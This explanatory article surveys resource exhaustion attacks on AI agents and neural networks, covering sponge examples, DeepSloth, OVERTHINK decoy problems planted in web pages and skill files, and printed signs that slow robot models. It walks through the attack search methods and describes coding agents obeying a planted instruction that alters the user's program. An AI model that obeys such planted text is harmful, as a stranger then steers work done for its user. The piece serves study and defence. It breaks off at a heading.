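# Resource exhaustion attacks that degrade an AI agent's judgment

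## The resources an agent spends and how running short affects its decisions

A resource exhaustion attack uses up something that a computer system needs in order to work, such as memory, processor time or network capacity. A familiar example is flooding a website with requests until it stops responding. An AI agent, which is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it finishes a task, also has limited resources. It can write only so much reasoning, process only so much text at once, and make only so many tool calls before time or money runs out. An attacker who uses up these resources may leave the agent running but cause it to make worse decisions than it would have made with more of them.

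Researchers have found many ways to make agents waste resources. This waste may or may not worsen their decisions, and it is easy to mistake evidence of waste for evidence of bad judgment.

### What each step uses up

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on each output and feeds the result into the next prompt. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to clear out old newsletters, but to check before deleting anything. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, gives the model this request and a list of tools. The model reasons about what to do and writes a tool call, such as a search for newsletters. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the history. The model then reads the whole history again, with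 the results at the end, and picks its next call.

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word, and providers charge by the token. The output includes reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working towards an answer and which providers often hide from the user. The number of reasoning tokens is not fixed in advance. In *OVERTHINK*, a study of attacks that inflate this hidden reasoning, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) note that more demanding inputs often lead to longer reasoning. They also report that a million output tokens cost $1.50 with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and $270 with GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive reasoning models.

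Reading also uses tokens, and the total grows quickly because the model rereads the task's history at every step. If a 10,000-token email enters the history at step 3 of a 20-step task and stays there, the model reads it 17 times, for a total of 170,000 input tokens before any discount for repeated text. If a task starts with *s* tokens and every step adds *r* more, the model reads *ns* + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. With a 2,000-token start and 1,000 new tokens per step, it reads 230,000 tokens over 20 steps and 860,000 over 40. An attacker can therefore increase the total by making the task take more steps, by making the results longer, or both.

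The history also takes up space in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. When the history nears that limit, many harnesses replace older parts with a summary. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a proposed defence against exhaustion attacks, tracks tokens separately from other limits. It counts input and output tokens across every call to the model, including calls the agent makes while recovering from a failure. It also caps the number of calls, the duration of each, the size of each tool result and the time for the whole job. A tool may use no tokens while it runs, but its output can use many once it is added to the history.

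### Cost, availability and judgment

Now suppose an attacker sends the user of the inbox assistant one email. It arrives among the newsletters, and its text makes the assistant waste tokens.

The assistant might work through the email at thirty times the usual expense, then list the right newsletters and ask before deleting them. The user notices nothing, but the bill is higher. This is a cost attack, which increases the tokens, money or energy used while leaving the answer correct. If the assistant is still working an hour later, or the service has timed out, this is an availability attack, which makes a system too slow to use or stops it altogether.

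Or the assistant might finish on schedule but delete the messages without asking. It might also ask first but wrongly list the bank's letters as newsletters. Both are examples of judgment degradation, in which an agent still answers and acts, but its answers are less accurate or its actions break rules it would otherwise keep. "Ask before deleting" is a standing rule, an instruction that applies for the whole session. Such rules are useful to researchers because anyone can check whether the agent kept them.

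A cost attack can become more harmful when it hits a hard limit. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may run out of output tokens or context space and pay for an incomplete or empty response. If the harness then halts with an error, the user loses availability, but if it continues with whatever the model had written so far, the user may get a bad decision without warning.

Bad decisions get in the way of an attacker who only wants to waste money, though. Kumar and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the poisoned source text makes the reasoning much longer than a clean text would and keeps the final answer close to the original, since users may flag wrong answers but rarely inspect the reasoning. An attack that meets this definition is evidence that judgment was not degraded, at least on the questions tested. Chen and colleagues likewise count an attack as successful even if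 the agent eventually completes its task, because the excess resource use is itself a harm. Papers like these can therefore report very large increases in token use without establishing whether the attacks degrade judgment.

### Who the attacker is

The attacker is usually a stranger who controls something the agent will read, such as a web page, shared document, code repository or email. The attacker cannot tamper with the model or the harness and may never see the conversation. Chen and colleagues also include database records and error messages, and specify that the attacker cannot edit the token ledger, change the budget rules, alter the model's settings or bypass the software that checks each call.

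Vassilev and colleagues call this capability "resource control", where the resources are documents and web pages, not tokens or time. It allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model will read in order to steer it. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A sentence in a newsletter and a sentence from the user both arrive as text, and the model has to work out which to obey. The attack often harms the agent's own user, who only asked for help with a third party's material. In a cost attack, the company running the application may pay for the extra tokens instead, because many applications offer free or flat-rate access.

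Some published attacks exceed these limits. Kumar and colleagues describe follow-up work by other groups, including one attack that needs access to the model's internals and two that must query the victim repeatedly, which leaves a pattern a defender could spot. The attacker in their own work can query the target model, or a similar one if that isn't possible, and then plants the finished text. Results from better-equipped attackers reveal a model's weaknesses but are less informative about what a stranger with a web page can do.

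### How to tell exhaustion from obedience

To show that an attack degrades an agent's judgment, a study has to measure the agent's decisions as well as the tokens it uses. The study can report the task success rate, which is the share of tasks whose final result passes the benchmark's check, or count wrong answers or broken rules. Many studies do this, but it is harder to show that the resource use caused the decisions to get worse.

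If an attacker plants a note on a web page telling the agent to solve a long puzzle first, and the agent then fails its task, the puzzle may have used up reasoning that the task needed. Or the agent may have lost track of its task because it followed the planted instruction, as can happen in ordinary prompt injection without exhausting any resource. In that case, a trivial puzzle would have worked just as well.

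A matched control can separate these explanations. It has the same position on the page, authoritative tone and approximate length as the attack, but its puzzle takes only one line to solve. Suppose the agent succeeds at 80% of tasks on clean pages and 60% with the long puzzle. If it scores 78% with the easy puzzle, the heavy reasoning accounts for nearly all of the loss. If it scores 61%, the loss comes from obedience or distraction, and a bigger token budget would barely help.

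The right control depends on the resource. If a token cap cuts the model off, researchers can run the same attack with a higher cap and see whether accuracy returns. If a summary has dropped a standing rule, they can put the rule back and leave the rest of the summary alone. If the attack relies on length alone, they need to test neutral filler of the same length to check that the content of the attacker's text didn't cause the drop in accuracy. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether exhaustion caused the drop. Kumar and colleagues compare six attacks and mark four of them as failing to preserve accuracy, which is a good reason to examine those four closely but doesn't show that exhaustion was the cause.

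Ordinary usage logs are even weaker evidence, because hard tasks use more tokens and also produce more mistakes. Long reasoning and wrong answers will therefore occur together even if neither causes the other.

### Earlier attacks on ordinary software

The idea of defeating a program with the input that takes the most work to process is much older than language models, and Kumar and colleagues credit it as their inspiration. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) applied it to hash tables, a common way to store and look up data. A hash table spreads items over many buckets so that each lookup searches only a short list, and inserting *n* items normally takes time proportional to *n*. Programmers had accepted a much slower worst case because it almost never happens by chance, but an attacker who knows how items are assigned to buckets can choose items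 that all fall into the same one. Each insertion then has to scan everything already in that bucket, and the total time grows with *n*².

Their experiments cover something close to all three outcomes. Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, slowed down. It took 14.57 minutes to load about 143,000 hostile addresses, against 10.55 minutes for random ones, or roughly 1.7 milliseconds more per request. Two versions of the programming language Perl took almost two hours over an input that should have taken two seconds, which for most purposes means the program had stopped. Bro, a system that watches network traffic for break-ins, was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic after six minutes of carefully chosen packets, sent over less bandwidth than a dial-up modem uses. A detector in that state can still raise alarms about the packets it reads, but it doesn't read most of them. The 71%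 counts dropped packets, not missed break-ins, so by the standard above it is a strong hint of lost judgment rather than a measurement of it.

Crosby and Wallach also found an early budget defence in a name server, which translates website names into network addresses. The server stopped searching a bucket after 100 entries and treated the name as one it had never stored. This cap is fairly safe because the fallback, a fresh lookup, is harmless. An agent cut off halfway through its reasoning has no such obvious fallback, so somebody has to design one. The inbox assistant, for example, could ask the user. Crosby and Wallach's own remedy was a better family of hash functions, with a proof that the attack fails against them. Vassilev and colleagues note that many defences for machine learning systems lack such guarantees.

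*Exploiting the Transients of Adaptation for RoQ Attacks on Internet Resources* (Guirguis, Bestavros and Matta, 2004) describes an attacker who aims to degrade a service rather than stop it. RoQ stands for "reduction of quality". When an internet connection loses data, the sender typically halves its speed and then builds it up again slowly. A short burst of hostile traffic makes every sender on a link slow down. The attacker then stops, waits for them to recover, and sends another burst. Because the senders keep slowing down and recovering, the link wastes much of its capacity, even though the attacker sends little traffic on average.

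To compare such attacks, they defined potency as damage divided by cost^(1/Ω), where Ω stands for the attacker's aggressiveness. At Ω = 1, potency is damage per unit of cost. As Ω grows, cost matters less, until the formula describes an attacker who seeks only maximum damage. Quiet attacks are hard to detect because the disturbances resemble normal ones, except that they never die down. They are also hard to prevent by redesigning the network, because the slow recovery they exploit is what makes connections share a link fairly. A rule that blunted the attack would make the network perform worse under normal conditions.

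Agents adapt to pressure too. A harness summarises the history when the context fills up, retries after an error, and may tell the model to wrap up as a limit approaches. An outsider who controls what the agent reads can trigger any of these sensible responses. The parallel is imperfect, because Guirguis and colleagues could write equations for how fast a link recovers, and we have no such equations for language models. But they were concerned with the quality of a service that stays up, which is much closer to judgment degradation than the usual picture of a crashed server.

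### How security lists classify the problem

Current security lists mostly treat resource exhaustion as a cause of financial loss and downtime. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a top ten of risks for applications that use language models. Its entry on exhaustion, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, names the dangers as denial of service, model theft, service degradation and economic losses, such as "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill on a pay-per-use service. The entry covers inputs that overflow the context window, but it describes the harm as wasted computation and disruption and doesn't mention worse decisions. Its references include sponge examples, which are inputs that drive up a neural network's energy use and delay.

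The OWASP entry mainly addresses attackers who send the queries themselves, so its advice includes quotas on how many requests one source can make. These quotas do little when the text that uses up the agent's resources arrives inside a single task from a legitimate user. Some of the other measures, such as timeouts and limits on input size, are more useful in that case. OWASP also recommends "graceful degradation", keeping part of a system working under heavy load. This is good advice for a web service but needs care with an agent, because a partly working agent can be worse for its user than one that has crashed. For example, an inbox assistant might lose the rule about asking before it deletes email but still have its delete tool.

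OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its top ten security risks for LLM applications in August, drawing on what it describes as thousands of real-world AI security incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists unbounded consumption sixth, just ahead of misinformation, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* confirms that the list is ranked. The new edition also maps its risks to a separate top ten for agentic applications, which OWASP (2025) released the previous December.

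In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to a system. An integrity violation makes the system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. They class planted instructions to carry out a time-consuming background task as an availability attack, and do the same for attacks that increase a predictive AI system's energy use and delay.

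Judgment degradation fits neither heading well. The system stays available, and its mistakes need not benefit the attacker in any particular way. Someone who wears down the inbox assistant, for example, may not care which emails it deletes. The taxonomy could still include the problem, since it lists a technique under every goal the technique can serve. But a security team that follows the availability heading will monitor costs and response times, and will miss an agent that breaks its rules while both stay normal.

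### Six routes to a bad decision

Pressure on an agent's resources can lead to a bad decision in at least six ways:

- The decision comes late, after the moment when the right answer would have helped.
- Extra reasoning derails the model and carries it away from an answer it would otherwise have got right.
- A token limit or a tight budget shortens the reasoning, and the agent acts on unfinished work.
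- Bulk dilutes the context, so that the model makes poorer use of an instruction or fact that is still there.
- The harness summarises or deletes old history to free space, and a standing rule disappears with it.
- Errors and misleading tool results trap the agent in an unproductive loop, which eats up the calls it needed for checking its work.

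## Sponge examples and attacks that make decisions late

A sponge example is an input that makes a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea in *Sponge Examples* (2020). They were concerned about drained batteries, overloaded data centres, and self-driving cars that take too long to interpret the road. A late answer can do as much damage as a wrong one, so delay is the most direct way for wasted computation to lead to a bad decision.

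### Why inputs of the same size differ in cost

Sponge examples exploit the fact that two inputs of equal length can need very different amounts of computation.

Inputs of the same length can require different amounts of work from a language model, partly because they split into different numbers of tokens. Common words usually take one token each, while unfamiliar words are broken into pieces. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a 16-letter word for a rare phobia takes 4 tokens, the same word with a typo takes 7, and 16 characters of letters alternating with slashes take 16. A translation model also refers back to the whole input and everything it has written so far each time it produces another token, so the total work grows roughly with input tokens multiplied by output tokens. An input that splits into many tokens and leads to a long output increases both numbers.

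Image classifiers usually resize every picture to the same dimensions and return one label, so an attacker can't make the input or output longer. An attacker can instead use an image that produces fewer zeros among the network's activations, the values that each layer passes to the next. Many networks turn every negative activation into zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so these chips use more energy when there are fewer zeros.

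### Searching for expensive inputs

Shumailov and colleagues used two kinds of search. One is a genetic algorithm that starts with a pool of random sentences or images and measures the energy or time that each one takes. It keeps the tenth that take the most, combines pairs of them (for text, the left part of one with the right part of another), makes some random changes and repeats. An attacker can run this search against a remote service because response times alone are enough to rank the candidates.

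The gradient-based search needs the network's parameters. It increases activations in all layers at once by adjusting an image's pixels to minimise −Σ‖*a*ₗ‖₂, where *a*ₗ is the activations of layer *l*. The search was used only on images because pixels, unlike letters, can be changed by tiny amounts.

Language models were far more vulnerable than image classifiers. The table gives some of the results on a graphics processor, as multiples of the resources needed to process natural text of the same length.

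| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 15 | 1.06× | 1.11× | 0.92× |
| Judging grammar | 50 | 1.86× | 2.06× | 1.27× |
| Resolving pronouns | 50 | 13.50× | 26.64× | 20.56× |
| English to French | 15 | 2.72× | 4.32× | 3.89× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.36× | 30.81× | 26.49× |

Random text accounts for a surprising amount of this effect. On the pronoun task, processing gibberish took 13.5 times as much energy as processing real sentences, without any search for harmful inputs. Sponge examples were also much less effective on models they weren't made for. Inputs evolved against one translation model slowed three others by factors of about 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 26 to 43 on the original.

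The best-known result comes from an attack on Microsoft Azure's commercial translator. With 50-character inputs and no knowledge of the system, Shumailov and colleagues raised its response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase was far larger than any they measured on their own machines, and they suspected that Azure was caching earlier requests, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the model itself. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters, yet Azure gave them confidence scores above 0.9.

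The search started from random strings, which have no correct translation, so the poor quality of a translation that long from 50 characters isn't evidence of lost judgment. A later attack called NMTSloth instead changes a single character or token in a real sentence so that the translator keeps generating text until it reaches its output limit. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports slowdowns of 85% to 3,153% on ordinary processors. It also reports that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. The size of the slowdown therefore depends on the operator's settings as well as on the attack.

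On image classifiers, sponge examples raised energy use by only 1–3%, even on a simulated chip that skips zeros. For ResNet-18, the average rose from 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules per image. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that could not reproduce even these results. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) reports that much simpler attacks based on uniform surfaces have similar effects and take a fraction of the computing time to make.

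### Keeping a network from stopping early

An early-exit network has small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers. If one of them assigns a label a high enough probability, the network returns that label and skips the remaining layers, which saves computation. An easy picture of a dog might need only a few layers, while an unusual one goes through all of them.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth*, built DeepSloth, an attack on this mechanism. It changes an image in ways people can't see, so that every intermediate classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the labels. With ten labels, for example, each gets about 10%. No intermediate classifier is confident, so the image goes through the whole network.

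To measure the slowdown, they plotted the fraction of images that had exited against the fraction of the full computation used, and called the area under the curve efficacy. It is close to 1 if most images exit very early and 0 if none do. The table shows the results for one network, based on VGG-16, on a standard set of small photos with ten labels.

| Input | Efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
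| Clean images | 0.77 | 88% |
| Ordinary attack that aims only for wrong labels | 0.85 | 10% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% |
| DeepSloth, adjusted to keep labels right | 0.02 | 81% |
| DeepSloth, adjusted to make labels wrong | 0.01 | 4% |
| One reusable DeepSloth change for all images | 0.62 | 65% |

The altered pixels cause nearly all of DeepSloth's errors, and the extra computation causes few or none of them. DeepSloth wipes out the savings and cuts accuracy from 88% to 13%, but the adjusted version wastes practically the same amount of computation and keeps accuracy at 81%. The ordinary attack does the reverse, making the network give wrong answers sooner. Without the middle rows, the results would look like a clear case of exhaustion ruining judgment. This comparison is about as close to a matched control as the older literature gets, although Hong and colleagues ran it to show how flexible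 the attack is.

The strong form of the attack also requires an attacker who knows the network in full and can alter each image before the network receives it, for example through a compromised camera. The reusable version is more practical, but it slows the network only a little.

Early exits matter most when a small first part of the network runs on a device and the rest runs on a distant server. In one test of this setup, the device normally sent 5% of images to the server, for an average delay of 0.5 milliseconds. DeepSloth raised the share to 96% and the delay to about 11 milliseconds, a slowdown of about 22×. On a harder set of images, the delay rose from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds, or about 1.5×. The paper's headline figure of a 1.5–5× increase is measured differently. As Gu and colleagues point out, it compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker spends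 on each image, not with the normal delay.

Language models with early exits have the same weakness. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, from 2023, reports that natural-looking changes to text removed much of the computational savings from three such designs, and that training on attack examples didn't help. GateDrain, a newer attack, targets systems in which a small model answers easy questions and passes uncertain ones to a larger model. According to Gu and colleagues, it raised the share of questions passed on from 46.3% to 99.9%. In a simulated service running near capacity, the slowest 1% of other users' requests took about ten times as long because everyone shared the larger model's queue.

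### Wasting energy without delaying the answer

Sponge poisoning attacks a model during training. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few of a model's training updates can make it waste energy on every input it later receives. An attacker could gain this control if the victim outsources training or shares it among many participants. Gu and colleagues report that controlling 5–15% of the updates raised energy use by up to 1.57× in simulation, while accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. An attacker who can only plant a web page or an email has no access to training updates.

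More recent work returns to attacks on inputs, this time against spiking neural networks. These networks communicate in brief pulses and use almost no energy when nothing fires, which suits them to small battery-powered sensors. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) increased the number of pulse-driven operations by 1.5–2.6× by tailoring a change to each input. The network still gave the same answer at least 98% of the time. They also designed the attack to add no noticeable delay, so the owner would mainly notice that the battery keeps running out.

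Tailoring the change to each input can take about four minutes, which is too slow for a live sensor. A reusable change can be computed once, in about a minute, but it raises the work by only 1.09–1.24×. It also alters 9–27% of the answers, according to figures that Gu and colleagues collected. Here the reusable change wastes less computation than the tailored one but damages the answers more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the waste caused the errors.

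### How delay turns a right answer into a wrong action

Delay can cause harm even when every answer is right. If a job has to finish by time *d* and finishes at time *f*, engineers call *d* − *f* its slack. A small delay makes no difference if slack is positive. Once slack is negative, the system has to act without the answer or act on it too late.

For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has an obstacle 40 metres ahead. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 13.8 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 26.2 metres, or 1.89 seconds. If the car's software normally takes 0.3 seconds to decide to brake, it has 1.59 seconds of slack.

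If an attack adds a one-second delay, the car travels 13.9 metres farther but still stops with about 8 metres to spare. With a two-second delay, it travels 27.8 metres farther and hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h. The software reached the same correct decision in both cases, so a test that checks only the decision would give both a perfect score.

Many robot benchmarks don't measure whether a model decides in time. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that some simulators pause the world while the model thinks, so their success rates only measure whether it chose well. The problem grows with the number of steps, because an agent that makes *N* calls before acting needs roughly *N* times the combined model, tool and network time of one call.

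Most software agents have looser deadlines than a car. The inbox assistant could take another minute to sort newsletters and still delete the same ones. An agent that checks a price, reasons for a minute and then places an order is more vulnerable to delay, because the price may have changed. The harm from a delay depends on how fast the agent's surroundings change, which a count of wasted tokens doesn't measure.

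### Evidence from robots and simulated cars

Experiments with no attacker give the cleanest evidence that delay alone causes failures. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) reports a small test in which a robot arm had to put a toy bear in a box. In half the trials, the target moved while the arm was reaching. The test added a fixed network delay and changed nothing else. With no added delay, a control method called VLASH succeeded in 100% of trials with a still target and 90% of those with a moving one. With a 400-millisecond delay, those rates fell to 60% and 30%. With a one-second delay, it failed every trial.

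Each of those figures comes from only ten trials, but a fall from nearly perfect to zero is unlikely to be chance. The paper's own method, which keeps part of the model next to the robot, still succeeded in 80% and 70% of trials with a one-second delay, so good design can greatly reduce the harm that delay causes.

A delay that is harmless on its own can also cause failures when combined with another problem. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) tested a robot model called π₀.₅ on picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate. A delay of 400 milliseconds did no harm under the camera view the model had trained on. When the researchers combined the delay with a shift in the physical setup, the robot knocked an unrelated bowl 19 centimetres and pressed on the table with a force of 201 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram object. Neither change caused this failure alone, so a safety test that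 tried each one separately would have missed it.

*VLALagBench* (2026), a benchmark for delays in robot control, attributes the damage to the robot either acting on an out-of-date view of the world or sitting idle while it waits. Which one happens depends on how the robot's software handles the wait, so the same delay can lead to a collision in one robot and a missed catch in another.

Attacks on self-driving software have produced more alarming results, but those results are harder to interpret. SlowTrack, a 2024 attack, alters camera images so that the car's software detects many objects that aren't there. The software compares each new detection with every object it is already tracking, so its work grows quickly as false detections accumulate. In simulation, about 95% of cars crashed under SlowTrack, compared with about 30% under the baseline attacks.

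The crash rate shows that the attack is dangerous in that simulator, but not that the delay causes the crashes. Gu and colleagues report an average slowdown of 28.4× for the whole camera system, but they also cite measurements in which the standard score for tracking accuracy fell from 57.19 to 1.08. A car that has lost track of nearly everything around it may well crash even if its computer is fast. To isolate the effect of the delay, the study needed a control in which the car received correct tracking results equally late.

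These attacks may also be impractical. Gu and colleagues discuss an independent evaluation in which four related attacks on object detectors, tested across 15 models, didn't transfer between model versions or sizes. An attacker would therefore need to know exactly which detector a car uses.

### A printed sign that slows a robot down

Another attack requires much less of the attacker, who doesn't touch the robot or know its instructions. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (July 2026) slowed down vision-language models, which take in both images and text, by putting a readable sign in front of the camera. The model reads the sign as part of the scene and starts reasoning about it.

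The search began with 1,500 short texts likely to provoke long answers, such as calculations, moral dilemmas and planning problems. A genetic algorithm then recombined parts of the most effective ones. Generating a full answer to each candidate could take more than 80 seconds, so the search scored only the first 32 tokens, based on words that tend to begin long answers. The score predicted the actual delay fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

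The four best texts were tested on 3,000 new road photos and three models from 2025, each instructed to give a driving decision in one sentence. Average slowdowns ranged from 1.15× to 6.96×, depending on the text and the model. For the worst one in twenty attacked images, the added delay was much longer than average, at least 29.5 seconds on Kimi-VL, 36.7 on Gemma3 and 69.5 on Qwen3-VL. A paper sign about two metres from the camera of a small robotic vehicle also caused slowdowns of 4.74× on Kimi-VL and about 2× on the other two models.

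As a control, Han and colleagues used a long sign about community classes. It left response times almost unchanged, at 0.97× to 1.04×, so the length of the attack text alone doesn't explain the delay. Decoy problems from the earlier OVERTHINK attack, printed in the same place, barely affected two of the three models. On one photo, the model took 8.2 seconds with the harmless sign and 47.7 seconds with the attack sign, going back and forth between the dilemma in the text and the road in the picture before choosing an action.

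The study doesn't test whether the attacks cause harm. The photos were static, the robotic vehicle stood still in an office, and an attack counted as successful whether or not the driving decision changed. The setup is also too slow for urgent driving decisions even without an attacker. It normally takes 8.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 114 metres.

A slower machine is a more plausible target. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 59 metres during the extra 39.5 seconds if it kept following its last command. If it stopped to wait, the sign would delay it instead, which is an availability attack. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* finds that researchers rarely specify what a robot should do while its model is still reasoning.

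## Decoy problems that make reasoning models overthink

A decoy problem is an irrelevant problem that an attacker plants in text the model will read. If the attack works, the model spends reasoning tokens on the decoy and still gives the user the right answer. Decoy problems had little effect on two of the three models in the printed-sign tests, but Kumar and colleagues built them for software that reads much more text from strangers, such as chatbots that search the web and coding agents that open other people's files. They first released OVERTHINK in February 2025 and have since added tests on coding agents and on models from 2026. They scored the answers as well as counting tokens, so their results also offer some evidence about judgment.

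### The attacker's objective

Let *q* be the user's question, *z* the text that the application retrieves to answer it, and *R*(*q*, *z*) the number of reasoning tokens the model then writes. That number varies from run to run, so the attacker cares about its expected value. The attacker looks for an altered text *z*′ that maximises

E[*R*(*q*, *z*′) | *y*′ ≈ *y*],

where *y* is the model's answer with the original text and *y*′ is its answer with the altered text. The answer must also show no trace of the decoy.

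We should read the results knowing that the condition after the bar gives no value to a decoy that makes the model reason at great length and then answer wrongly. An attacker who follows this objective therefore discards the decoys that most damage judgment, though one who didn't care about being noticed might keep them.

### Why Sudoku costs more than an olympiad problem

Easier problems can produce longer reasoning than harder ones. Across three models from 2024 and early 2025 (o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1), Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and 1,464 for quantum physics questions.

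Markov decision processes came second, with 14,932 tokens. These are simple descriptions of a situation that moves between states, with a reward at each one, and the task is to work out how much reward to expect from each state. Like Sudoku, this takes many small steps, and the model can check each one. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this checking makes the reasoning so long. A model that finds a mistake goes back and tries again, but on an olympiad problem it often can't tell whether a step was right, so it is less likely to go back.

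They offer this as a hypothesis and don't test it directly. The size of the gap also depends on the model. o1 used more than three times as many tokens on Sudoku as on the olympiad problems, but DeepSeek-R1 used only about 1.4 times as many.

### Searching for stronger decoys

Two decoys of the same type can lead a model to generate very different numbers of tokens, so the attacker searches for those that produce the most. The attacker starts with a small pool of decoys and runs each one several times alongside a stand-in question. Each decoy's score is the average logarithm of its token counts, which keeps one unusually long run from dominating. The attacker then gives some of the best decoys to a language model to generate new variants, tests these, adds them to the pool and repeats the process.

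This score ignores whether the model's answers are correct. The attacker addresses correctness afterwards by adding instructions that give the model a plausible reason to solve the decoy and leave the solution out of its answer. The attacker tries several versions and keeps the one that adds the most reasoning without being noticed.

The attacker can then insert one of two kinds of decoy. A context-agnostic decoy is a template that fits into any page. A context-aware decoy refers to the subject of one page and appears to be part of it, so it takes more work to write but is harder to remove.

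In a test on 50 factual questions, a basic context-agnostic decoy multiplied GPT-5's reasoning by 6.4, and the search raised this to 21.2. The best context-aware decoy multiplied it by 27.7. GPT-5's accuracy was 86% without an attack and 80–88% with one. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 90% to between 78% and 86%, depending on the decoy.

The attacker doesn't always need access to the target model. Decoys tuned on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 12×, slightly more than decoys tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys tuned on o1-mini increased o1's reasoning by only 2.9×.

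### What happened to the answers

The largest test used a context-agnostic decoy on nine models, most from 2025. FreshQA contains factual questions that the models answered using Wikipedia pages, and SQuAD asks about short Wikipedia passages. MuSR has three tasks based on long stories: naming a murderer, working out where a character would look for an object, and assigning people to jobs. The accuracy columns below show the nine models' average scores.

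| Task | Questions per model | Increase in reasoning | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 100 | 3–13× | 79.7% | 78.7% | 6 of 9 |
| SQuAD | 100 | 13–46× | 99.2% | 98.0% | 3 of 9 |
| Murder mysteries | 50 | 2–11× | 68.9% | 63.3% | 8 of 9 |
| Object placement | 50 | 2–12× | 48.4% | 47.1% | 7 of 9 |
| Team allocation | 50 | 1–7× | 64.9% | 63.1% | 6 of 9 |

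The 46× figure for SQuAD mostly reflects how easy the questions were. Without the decoy, o1 used about 160 reasoning tokens per SQuAD question and 570 per FreshQA question. The decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, but the increase on FreshQA was only 13× because o1 was already reasoning for longer.

Accuracy barely changed on most tasks, rising for some models and falling for others. On team allocation, for example, o1's accuracy rose from 56% to 64%, while Gemini 2.5's fell from 72% to 62%.

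Murder mysteries are the main exception. Claude 3.7's accuracy fell the most, from 80% to 66%, or from 40 correct answers to 33 on 50 stories. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 3, so this result alone could be due to chance. Comparing the answers story by story might narrow the interval, but that can't be done from the totals.

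The pattern across models is more suggestive. If each model's accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the nine would do worse only about 2% of the time. But all nine were tested on the same kind of stories with the same kind of decoy, so their results aren't really independent, and this task had the most striking result of the five. I take this as a hint that decoys hurt multi-step reasoning.

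Even if the losses are real, they don't look like the result of longer reasoning. If exhaustion caused the errors, the models that reasoned the most should have lost the most points. Claude 3.7 had the largest drop after adding only about 1,100 reasoning tokens per story, while o1 added 6,400 and lost two points. DeepSeek-R1 mostly ignored the decoy, adding about 330 tokens, and still lost six points. The planted text may have distracted the models instead, but the study has no matched control to separate these explanations.

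Grok had the only large drop in accuracy on an easy task, from 100% to 90% on SQuAD. Chance is a less convincing explanation here because there were 100 questions and Grok made no errors to begin with. However, Grok's input grew from about 200 to 1,140 tokens, while most models' grew from about 160 to 490, so something else differed in that run.

### Coding agents

Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in 90 small software projects. They split the decoys evenly among the code, README files (which describe a project), and skill files (which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task). The agents had to build things like a blackjack game, and three automated tests checked each result.

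Decoys worked best in skill files, where they increased reasoning by a factor of 4.3 in Codex (running GPT-5.4), 2.8 in Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) and 12.7 in OpenCode (Kimi K2.6). The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17×, which doesn't match these results. Counting only reasoning tokens understates the waste, because some agents wrote extra programs to solve the decoy. When the decoy was in the code, Claude Code's reasoning rose only to 1.1× its normal level, but its other output more than doubled.

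Every agent passed every test, with and without the attack. But with 30 projects for each type of file, the true failure rate for each type could still be as high as about 10%. The tasks were also easy for the agents, so a small loss of ability might not have shown up.

Another reason not to treat these runs as harmless is that the agent may obey a planted instruction, which is a different failure from exhaustion. To give the agent a reason to solve the decoy, the attacker asked it to change a minor detail of the finished program, such as a colour, depending on the solution. An agent that does this has let a stranger alter its user's program, even though the tests still pass.

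### Newer models

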